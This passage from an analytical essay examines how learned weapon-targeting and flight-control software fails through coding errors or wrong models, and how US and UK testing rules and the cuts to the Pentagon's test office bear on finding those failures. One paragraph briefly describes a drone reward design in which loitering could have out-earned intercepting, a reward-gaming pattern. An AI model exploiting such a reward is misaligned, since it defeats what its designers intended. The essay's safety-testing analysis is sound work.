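A network multiplies and adds its inputs, such as the brightness of each pixel, in many layers until it has a score for each possible answer. The multipliers are called *weights*. During training, a program compares the network's answer with the label, measures the error with a formula called the *loss*, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

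New weight = old weight − step size × rate at which the loss rises with that weight

The finished model is a list of perhaps millions of weights, and usually no single weight represents a turret or a gun barrel. Engineers can print the list, but they have nothing to compare it with. US military safety rules require a thorough code check for critical weapon functions. In *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, Nagy and Miller (2021) consider this check impractical for learned functions.

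People still write everything around the network, including the labelling instructions, the loss formula, the training program, and the software that feeds it sensor data in the field. Coding errors can occur in any of these.

### Coding errors that only lower the score

Nagy and Miller give the example of a weapon that recognises a turning point on its route, but somebody has labelled the point's elevation as 1,500 feet instead of 1,500 metres. The ground there is more than a kilometre higher than the label says, so the weapon may well fly into it.

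Software can also scale images differently in use than in training. Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, describe a small drone that uses a camera and a neural network to intercept other drones. Their simulation relates a target's distance to its width in the image:

Distance = focal length in pixels × real width ÷ width in the image

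The camera's focal length is about 1,108 pixels when the image is 1,280 pixels wide, so a target two metres wide and 50 metres away spans about 44 pixels. Suppose the software on a similar drone shrinks each image to half its width but still uses the original focal length. The target now spans 22 pixels, the formula gives a distance of 100 metres, and the network steers as if the target were twice as far away as it is.

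The mistake in this example would not crash the program, because 100 metres is a valid distance. If the same mistake were also present in training, it might do no harm, because the network would learn to steer by the doubled distances. Patriot's clock errors cancelled in a similar way while every conversion shared them. Training can also make up for part of an error, so that the network scores only a few points lower than it should. Nobody knows in advance what a correct program would score, so a slightly lower score doesn't look like a fault.

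*BVR Sim* (2026), which presents an air combat simulator, shows how much the effect of one set-up fault can vary. The researchers used *reinforcement learning*, in which a network tries actions in a simulator and training adjusts its weights to earn more reward. The network's commands go through a controller with separate parameters for each aircraft type. In one experiment, they deliberately gave every aircraft the F-16's parameters. The table shows how often a network trained on all five types won its simulated fights.

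| Aircraft | Wins with its own parameters (%) | Wins with the F-16's parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 65.9 | 65.6 |
| F-15 | 52.9 | 35.7 |
| F/A-18 | 33.5 | 0.8 |
| F-22 | 77.1 | 0.3 |
| F-4N | 47.1 | 44.7 |

The F-22's collapse would be easy to notice, but the F-4N lost only 2.4 percentage points, about the difference that chance produces between two sets of 960 fights. A tester who tested the software only on the F-4N would probably have approved it.

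### How a learned model goes wrong

A wrong model often comes from unrepresentative data. Sparrow and colleagues imagine a program that learns to recognise cats from pictures of house cats and tigers, and then does badly on cougars. A network can also learn to rely on something that appears alongside the target. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. A network trained on tanks photographed at a single test range could learn to recognise the range rather than the tanks.

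A badly chosen training goal can do as much damage as bad data. Van Hamersveld and colleagues reward their drone for every step that brings it closer to the target and add a bonus when it intercepts. With a fixed bonus, the drone might have collected more reward by loitering near the target than by intercepting it, so they made the bonus shrink with time.

Sometimes a network can't represent something important, no matter what data it is trained on. The interceptor's network receives three snapshots half a second apart, which can't properly show a motion that repeats more than once a second. Van Hamersveld and colleagues accept this limit because the newest snapshot is updated 50 times a second and includes speeds and turning rates directly. Similarly, a classifier whose only possible answers are military vehicles can't label anything a school bus.

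### Checks on the training software

Engineers can test the training code without knowing what a tank looks like, because they know how correct code should behave in certain artificial situations.

| Check | Result if the code is right |
|---|---|
| Train on ten images until the loss stops falling | The network labels all ten correctly |
| Train on artificial images labelled by a known rule | It labels new artificial images almost perfectly |
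| Shuffle all the labels, set some images aside for testing, and retrain | Accuracy on the test images falls to chance |
| Put one image through both the training software and the field software | The same numbers reach the network |
| Retrain several times with separately written code | The average accuracy is the same |

The ten-image check finds faults in the training process, such as weights that never change. It doesn't find bad labels, because a network can memorise wrong labels as easily as right ones. Training on artificial images is like testing a radar tracker on self-generated data, and likewise can't reveal a wrong model.

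Shuffling the labels shows whether the answers are leaking into the test. Once the labels are random, the pictures contain no information about them, so a score above chance means the program is getting the answers some other way. Copied images are a likely cause. Engineers often repeat the few pictures they have of a rare target, and Sparrow and colleagues warn that this makes all test sets look alike. If the engineers make the copies before they set aside the test images, some of the same pictures will appear in both the training set and the test set.

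Comparing two separately written training programs is harder than comparing two ordinary programs, because a single correct training program produces a different network each time it starts from different random weights. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network of the time, on the same photographs of everyday objects. They changed only the *random seed*, the number that determines the random starting weights. The copies classified 75.9 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points, but any two copies gave different answers for 16 per cent of those images.

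Testers therefore have to compare average scores instead of individual answers. With a spread this small, if networks from a second training program scored half a point lower, the difference would be five standard deviations, and one of the two programs would probably contain a coding error.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues were more interested in performance under stress. When they coarsely pixelated the test images, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 percentage points, 24 times as large as before. A copy's score on ordinary images barely predicted its score on pixelated ones. In another experiment, the performance of ten networks trained to detect eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera not used in training than on the ordinary test, though there were only 287 images from that camera.

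The cause resembles the loose specification in Smith's example, which let a program answer 1 and 14. Many different networks can fit the same training data, and the random seed determines which one the engineers get. D'Amour and colleagues call this *underspecification*. They contrast it with cases like the ink marks, where the training data favour the wrong rule, so identically trained networks should show the same defect.

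Testers can use this contrast to diagnose a failure. Suppose they train ten copies of a model with different random seeds, and all ten do well on the ordinary test. If all ten then fail in the same way on field data, the testers should suspect the training data, the goal or the field software. If only some copies fail, the training data probably didn't determine how the model would behave on the field data.

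The 2020 networks are old, and nobody seems to have published a comparable study with 50 copies of a military network. More recent work partly accounts for the problem. *BVR Sim* says its results on wrong controller parameters can't support claims about the training method, because they don't compare several seeds.

### The Air Force trial of 2021

The best-known military case of a learned model failing on unfamiliar data is thinly documented. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, and Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) summarised them that December. An experimental target-recognition program had worked well under perfect conditions, with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data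 from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was confident that it was right 90 per cent of the time. A user who relied on that confidence would expect about 10 mistakes in 100 identifications but get about 75.

Simpson blamed the training data. He was probably right, but the Air Force doesn't seem to have published a test report, and the article doesn't give the number of images or the type of sensor. The angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed at once, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from the angle. A coding error could also have lowered the score in much the same way, for example if the software had scaled the second sensor's images wrongly.

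Retraining on the new images wouldn't have settled this, because a network can learn from wrongly scaled images too. A better check would have been to view an object of known size with both sensors and measure it in the images that reached the network. Air Force Times has since described the 25 per cent as accuracy "in real conditions", but Defense One mentions only a test.

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) gives much better evidence about viewing angle. It tests networks that identify vehicles in radar images, a task where guessing would be right 2.5 per cent of the time. The networks scored 83 to 89 per cent at the angles used in training, but averaged 57.9 per cent when trained at one angle and tested 15 degrees away. A coding error is unlikely to explain that drop if the same software gave good results at the familiar angles. The drop also has a physical explanation,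 because the length of a vehicle's shadow and the parts that reflect most strongly change with the radar's angle, and they change fastest when the radar points steeply down. The Air Force program's collapse at a near-vertical angle is therefore plausible, though its sensor may not have been a radar.

Training at more angles didn't help when the total number of images stayed the same. When tested at 45 degrees, networks trained only at 30 degrees scored 71.0 per cent, and networks trained at both 30 and 60 degrees scored 71.3. The networks trained at two angles had fewer images from each. More images at every angle might help, but the researchers did not test this. The military often can't get them, because pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to collect than pictures of pedestrians, as Defense One notes.

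To look for such failures, testers should set aside whole groups of data instead of a random sample. If all the photographs come from one site in one summer, randomly chosen test images will share those conditions with the training images. Testing at another site, in winter, or with another sensor would expose a network that had relied on those conditions. According to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeats, the Maven targeting system identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

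Even a careful list of test conditions can miss something. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an October 2020 sales presentation by a military sensor company. An executive boasted that the company's algorithm could distinguish military from civilian vehicles, while the video showed a person in a car park and a tree marked as identical targets.

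### From the simulator to the aircraft

A network that flies an aircraft usually learns in a simulator, which is itself a model written by people. Van Hamersveld and colleagues' simulator treats the target as a moving point and the interceptor's fuselage as a block of uniform density. It doesn't model how the aircraft flies after a stall, so the researchers penalised the network for getting close to one. The network can learn only about what the simulator models, so a test flight is partly a test of the simulator.

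The US Air Force has run most of the public trials with the X-62A, a modified F-16 with a safety pilot on board. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the first flights by learned programs, in December 2022, met no major problems but showed "some differences compared to simulation-based results". In *Autonomy for the World*, Shield AI, one of the companies involved, says its program closed in too aggressively for a gun shot. Pilots suggested limiting closing speed according to the distance to the target, and the engineers added that limit to the training. This changed what the program learned to do, which suggests the fault was in the training goal or the simulator, not in the code. This is the company's own account, so it may leave out less flattering problems.

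A later project, Have Remy, tried to make the step from simulator to aircraft more reliable. In 2025, Lockheed Martin and the Air Force Test Pilot School trained dozens of programs to evade missiles in simplified simulations whose conditions varied at random. A program that works on many slightly different simulated aircraft is more likely to work on the real one. Varying the conditions helps when the simulator has a wrong value, such as too little drag, but not when it leaves something out entirely. The best programs moved to more realistic simulators, and Aerospace America reports that at least five of them flew the X-62A that autumn.

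Lockheed Martin, quoted in The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026), said that more than 100 test points showed "robust sim-to-real transfer". Air Force participants agreed that the behaviour had carried over, as the project had set out to show. The missiles were still simulated, however, so the flights are decent evidence that the simulated F-16 resembled the real one but provide hardly any evidence about how closely the simulated missile resembled a real one.

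One program surprised the crew by banking right and pushing the nose down to turn left, which made them float out of their seats. This may have been a good manoeuvre by the written goal of evading the missile, and it is a fault only if somebody decides that a program must fly as a pilot would.

The Test Pilot School's students also gave feedback on monitoring software that compares a program's behaviour in flight with its behaviour in the simulator. Like a tracker's residual, a difference between the two can come from a coding error or a wrong model. Testers could find out which by recording the network's inputs in flight and replaying them through the same network on the ground. If the commands differ from those given in flight, the fault is in the aircraft's software. If they match, the aircraft ran the network correctly, and the testers should check whether the inputs were right before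 suspecting the simulator.

Real sensors add another place where faults can occur. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the X-62A made 27 intercepts in eight flights under the control of learned programs. *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (Lockheed Martin, 2026) reports that an infrared sensor on the aircraft tracked a real T-38 jet, whereas earlier tests had used simulated target data. Neither account gives the number of attempted intercepts, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate.

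Van Hamersveld and colleagues tested an interceptor whose misses could have come from either the network that steered it or the vision software that found the target. To tell these faults apart, they flew the aircraft against a virtual target, which tested the steering without the vision software. They also found that flight data reached the network only 10 to 20 times a second, compared with 40 to 50 times in training. The aircraft later intercepted manoeuvring drones in real flights.

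DARPA (2026) announced in July that a learned program had also flown a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. Its programme manager said that "many hard questions remain" about how such programs would perform in the confusion of war. Cummings (2026) argues in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, from experience with self-driving cars, that only real-world testing uncovers some failures, and that relying on simulation alone for weapons could lead to catastrophic oversights. The X-62A flights support her first point, because the pilots did not notice Shield AI's over-aggressive approach until they were in the air.

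### Do the training data act as a specification?

Some of these cases suggest that the distinction does not hold. If the labelled pictures are the only definition of a tank, then a network that fits them has met its specification, and any failure in the field comes from a wrong model. Even a mislabelled picture would be part of the specification. Sparrow and colleagues come close to saying that neither category fits when they write that the cougar problem is "neither an error in the design nor a bug in the code".

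The cougar problem still fits the definition of a wrong model quite well, because the training pictures lacked something that mattered. Sparrow and colleagues also want testers to check whether a faulty module was coded incorrectly or is working as designed. If it is working as designed, they should ask whether the algorithm, the training data or the hardware caused the fault. These questions would make little sense if the distinction no longer held.

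The opposing view is that the distinction survives because the training and field software still have ordinary specifications. The air-combat experiment is strong evidence for this. The network in the F-22 had the same weights in both tests, and its win rate fell from 77 per cent to almost nothing because the software around it loaded the wrong file. An engineer could find that fault by reading a list of aircraft and files, and repair it without retraining the network. The halved image is an equally clear case. The interceptor's slow flight data are a less clear one, because 10 to 20 updates a second counts as an error only if somebody has written down that the network needs 50.

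Labels are the hardest case for this view. Recording a height in feet is a coding error if the data format requires metres. But suppose two people disagree about whether a shape under a camouflage net is a tank or a lorry, and the labelling instructions don't cover the case. Then neither label breaks a written rule. More detailed instructions would make one of the labels an error in some of these disputes, but they could never cover every picture.

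Underspecification is a problem for both views. Two copies of a network can have the same code and training data, yet only one fails on pixelated images. We can call the data an incomplete specification and the result a wrong model, but we still wouldn't know what to fix, since retraining with another seed might remove the problem by luck.

On the whole, the second view holds up better, at least for the software around the network. The first is right about the weights, because nobody can show that a single weight breaks a specification. But engineers can still tell whether most failures come from a coding error or a wrong model if they have kept the training data, the code and the random seed. They can correct a suspected coding error, retrain on the same data, and see whether the failure goes away. They should do this with several seeds, since a single retrained network might behave differently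 only because it had a different random start.

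## Do testing rules require a search for both kinds of failure?

Even engineers who can tell the two kinds of failure apart may not look for both when they are in a hurry, unless a rule requires it. The car industry has the clearest rules, with a separate standard for each kind of failure. American and British military rules require verification and validation together, and give testers a lot of freedom to decide how hard to look for a wrong model.

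### Two standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2018, covers hazards that arise when a car's electronics malfunction, whether because of a failed chip or a coding error. In both cases the car does something its designers didn't intend. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that remain when nothing malfunctions, such as when the specification leaves something out or a sensor isn't good enough for fog. It also covers misuse that designers can foresee, such as a driver who stops watching the road.

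The split between the two standards only roughly matches the division between coding errors and wrong models. A camera that can't see through fog falls under ISO 21448 even if the designers' model predicts its performance exactly, and ISO 26262 also requires some validation of the complete vehicle. But a team that follows both standards has to make two searches, even if one finds nothing.

ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. If a situation is known and hazardous, engineers test it and then change the function, or restrict where the car may drive, until the remaining risk is acceptable. They can't do that for hazardous situations they don't know about, so the standard requires them to search for these, for example through long drives in varied traffic or randomly generated simulations, and to show that the remaining risk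 is acceptably low. They then treat each one they find like any other known hazard.

A pedestrian on a crosswalk in Tempe was a known situation that Uber's car could presumably handle. A person pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk was a hazardous situation and probably an unknown one, since the NTSB found that the design didn't account for jaywalkers. ISO published a preliminary version of the standard about ten months after that crash.

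### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule for armed autonomous systems is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It requires "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation" and "realistic" developmental and operational testing. Verification should catch coding errors, while validation and realistic testing can expose a wrong model. Together they should provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as anticipated in "realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries".

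The 2012 version said "ensure" where the new one says "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre (2023) calls a softer requirement. The new wording is more realistic, because no series of trials can ensure that a weapon will work. But it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

The directive's definition of failure includes both "software coding errors" and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" in a long list that also covers jamming, decoys and human error. But the directive doesn't require a separate search for each kind, so a project could do a great deal of verification and hold a realistic trial that was too narrow to reveal much.

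Testers of systems with AI must "verify and validate that the AI is robust according to design requirements", but a weapon can pass that test even if the requirements omit something. Another provision goes further by calling for analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", which requires people to look for behaviour that no requirement mentions. Before fielding, officials must also confirm that somebody will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use. This monitoring helps more with a model that goes out of date than with one that was wrong from the start.

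The military services carry out the tests. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees development tests, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether systems on that office's oversight list have met the standard in realistic conditions. Three senior officials also review most new kinds of autonomous weapon, once before formal development and again before fielding. At the first review, they must verify that the design and the planned use account for "risks to non-targets". That review may be the best chance to catch a wrong model, since changing the design is still fairly cheap.

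The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews in urgent cases, but can't use that waiver to skip testing. Supervised weapons that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the reviews, though they still need testing. A Patriot battery in automatic mode seems to fit this exemption, so the senior reviewers might never examine the type of weapon that had both kinds of failure in the two US wars with Iraq.

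The 2023 text is apparently still in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update by 3 September, but no new version seems to have become public by early October. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026), a US senator, expressed concern about a revision that "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation". He also fears that an enemy could deliberately trigger a friendly-fire incident in an allied country to make the ally restrict American bases. An enemy could do this by staging a situation that the designers had left out of the model, without breaking into any software.

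Congress may add its own requirements. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee has approved draft rules on autonomous weapons and a House committee has approved a less extensive version, but their final passage is uncertain.

### Levels of rigour in MIL-STD-882E

For system safety, the directive refers developers to MIL-STD-882E, a military standard from 2012. Engineers rate each software function by how severe an accident it could cause and how much control it has over dangerous hardware. They use the degree of control instead of a failure probability, which is very hard to estimate for software. A function that could kill people and that nobody can interrupt in time gets the highest rating.

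At that level, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. One level down, they can leave out the code analysis, and at the next level they can also leave out the design analysis. Below that, they need only do safety testing. Software with no effect on safety requires neither analysis nor safety testing.

Requirements analysis therefore continues after code analysis has stopped, which makes sense if most serious software accidents begin in requirements. But analysts can study a requirement at length without noticing what it leaves out. The standard's hazard analysis is more likely to expose a wrong model because it starts from possible accidents and works back to their causes.

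### Newer manuals and the British rules

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, gives procedures for the late stage of testing, when users try out the complete weapon. Of the Pentagon's documents, it should matter most for finding wrong models. The test office issued it that December, less than six months before losing most of its staff.

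The Department of Defense (2025) published a guidebook for the earlier, developmental stage that September. It recommends adversarial testing and assurance cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe, with evidence for each step. Reviewers can challenge the assumptions in these arguments one at a time. The guidebook also recommends "cognitive instrumentation", which in practice means recording what the program perceived and why it acted. These are good ways to find a wrong model, but the guidebook presents them as emerging best practices, so a project manager has more freedom to skip them than anything in the directive.

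A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 deals mainly with coding errors. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers must treat AI-written code as unverified and check it for logical errors and subtle bugs before using it. A person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. The same review applies to AI-written tests. However, a reviewer looking for bugs may not notice what the specification omits.

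Britain's JSP 936, a November 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI, covers systems from planning to use. It makes a senior officer in each major part of the ministry responsible for that part's use of AI. The ministry's 2022 principles, which underlie the directive, require AI to meet its design criteria and perform as expected, and call for continued testing when forces use it in new contexts. The first requirement mostly concerns the specification, but a test in a new context could reveal a wrong model.

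### A concrete pump that resembles a rocket launcher

A loitering munition is a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives on it. Suppose one is designed to attack truck-mounted rocket launchers, and its code has no errors. Its model includes launchers, tanks, cars, buses and ordinary trucks, but not concrete pumps, which are trucks with a long folded boom. The program gives every vehicle the closest available label, so it labels a concrete pump a launcher and attacks it.

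The car standards don't apply to weapons, but they make a useful comparison.

| Rule | Who looks, and when | Would they find the omission? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Developers, before release | Probably not, because nothing malfunctions |
| ISO 21448 | Developers, before release and in service | Perhaps, because they have to search for unknown hazards |
| MIL-STD-882E | Safety engineers, throughout development | Not from the code, but perhaps in the hazard analysis |
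| Directive 3000.09, first review | Senior officials, before formal development | Only if someone asks which civilian vehicles look like launchers |
| Directive 3000.09, operational test | The service and the test office, before fielding | Only if the trial includes a concrete pump or something similar |
| JSP 936 | The project team and its senior officer, throughout the system's life | Perhaps, when forces take the weapon somewhere new |
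| Pentagon instruction on AI-written code | Developers, before they add the code | No |

A realistic trial could easily miss the problem. Suppose one vehicle in 1,000 in the area is a concrete pump, and the testers show the munition 200 vehicles picked at random from local traffic:

Chance that the trial includes at least one concrete pump = 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18 per cent

If the army then launches 100 of these munitions and each examines 500 vehicles, the munitions will encounter about 50 concrete pumps. The directive requires realistic conditions but doesn't specify what civilian traffic a trial should include. Its emphasis on adaptive adversaries may lead planners to concentrate on decoys and jamming and overlook civilian vehicles such as concrete pumps. They would probably do better to ask a local resident which vehicles use the region's roads, and then borrow one of each type for the trial.

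### The cut to the operational-test office

In the United States, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation was largely responsible for insisting on such a trial. Congress created the office more than 40 years ago amid concerns that the services weren't testing their weapons adequately. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel.

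Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that Hegseth cited an internal review, which had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). MeriTalk's *DOD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* quotes the announcement, which shows that he also wanted to place more trust in the combatant commands, which direct American forces in the field. That November he made the wider argument in a speech, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Presumably, his reasoning was that troops are also in danger while they wait for a weapon.

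Critics objected mainly to the loss of independence. Former senior officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* accepted that weapons might reach the field sooner, but with less scrutiny from people outside the services. Senator Elizabeth Warren told Hegseth that the decision would lead to service members' deaths (Office of Senator Warren, 2025).

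GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists the authorised civilian posts:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The first cut was about two thirds by these figures, but 74 per cent according to Warren's office. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office being cut had 82 civilians beforehand, so the sources evidently counted different things.

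The cyber team has nearly recovered its former size, whereas the land team has about a quarter of its former posts. Cyber testers look for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, many of which are coding errors. A munition that mistakes a concrete pump for a launcher would more likely fall to the land team. The imbalance seems unintended, and the number of posts is only a rough measure of expertise. But staffing has so far recovered less in the areas where I would expect many wrong models of vehicles and terrain to turn up.

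The number of weapon programmes on the office's oversight list also fell, from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. Some had finished testing or been cancelled, so not all of the drop reflects lost scrutiny. Even with the shorter list, there were about 3.8 programmes per authorised civilian post in January 2026, up from 3.0 before the cut. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) adds that the list included only 15 of roughly 110 projects on the Pentagon's "middle tier" route, which fields weapons faster by skipping some of the usual steps. Staff worry that the services could use this route to avoid operational tests.

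Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes to oversee, some outside their own fields, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. They had just lost many of their colleagues and may be judging the cut too harshly. GAO found no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with a problem that the office had missed, though such a case might take years to discover.

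The cut probably matters more for wrong models than for coding errors. Contractors and the services still review code and test it against the specification without the test office's help. Finding a wrong model takes someone who is free to question the specification and knows enough about the field to see what is missing. Staff told GAO that they lacked expertise in electronic warfare, for example. A specialist might ask whether neighbouring radars could create false tracks, as they may have done in the F/A-18 case, but an officer reassigned from another field might not.

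A larger office would not have been enough by itself, because operational tests had revealed that Patriot could misclassify aircraft as missiles and nobody fixed the problem.

### Reused results and withdrawn reports

A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 speeds up approval of counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a military service may not repeat a safety review of the same system and use case unless a material change creates new risk. Officials must also reuse existing test results for commanders who face the same threat.

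This is reasonable for coding errors, because identical software has the same bugs everywhere. It is riskier for wrong models. Two bases may face the same enemy drones, but if only one lies under the approach to a civilian airport, a test at the other would show little about how the weapon treats airliners. The risk will depend largely on whether officials count a new location as a material change.

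Outsiders can also see less of what the testers find. In August 2026, Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* reported that the test office had removed its annual reports from public view, despite a legal duty to publish them online. Readers now need a Defense Department access card. An official said that adversaries could use AI to assemble profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That concern is fair, particularly for wrong models, because an enemy can exploit a published gap until someone closes it. But the restriction also shuts out independent engineers and researchers, who might have recognised a false assumption that the designers and testers shared.
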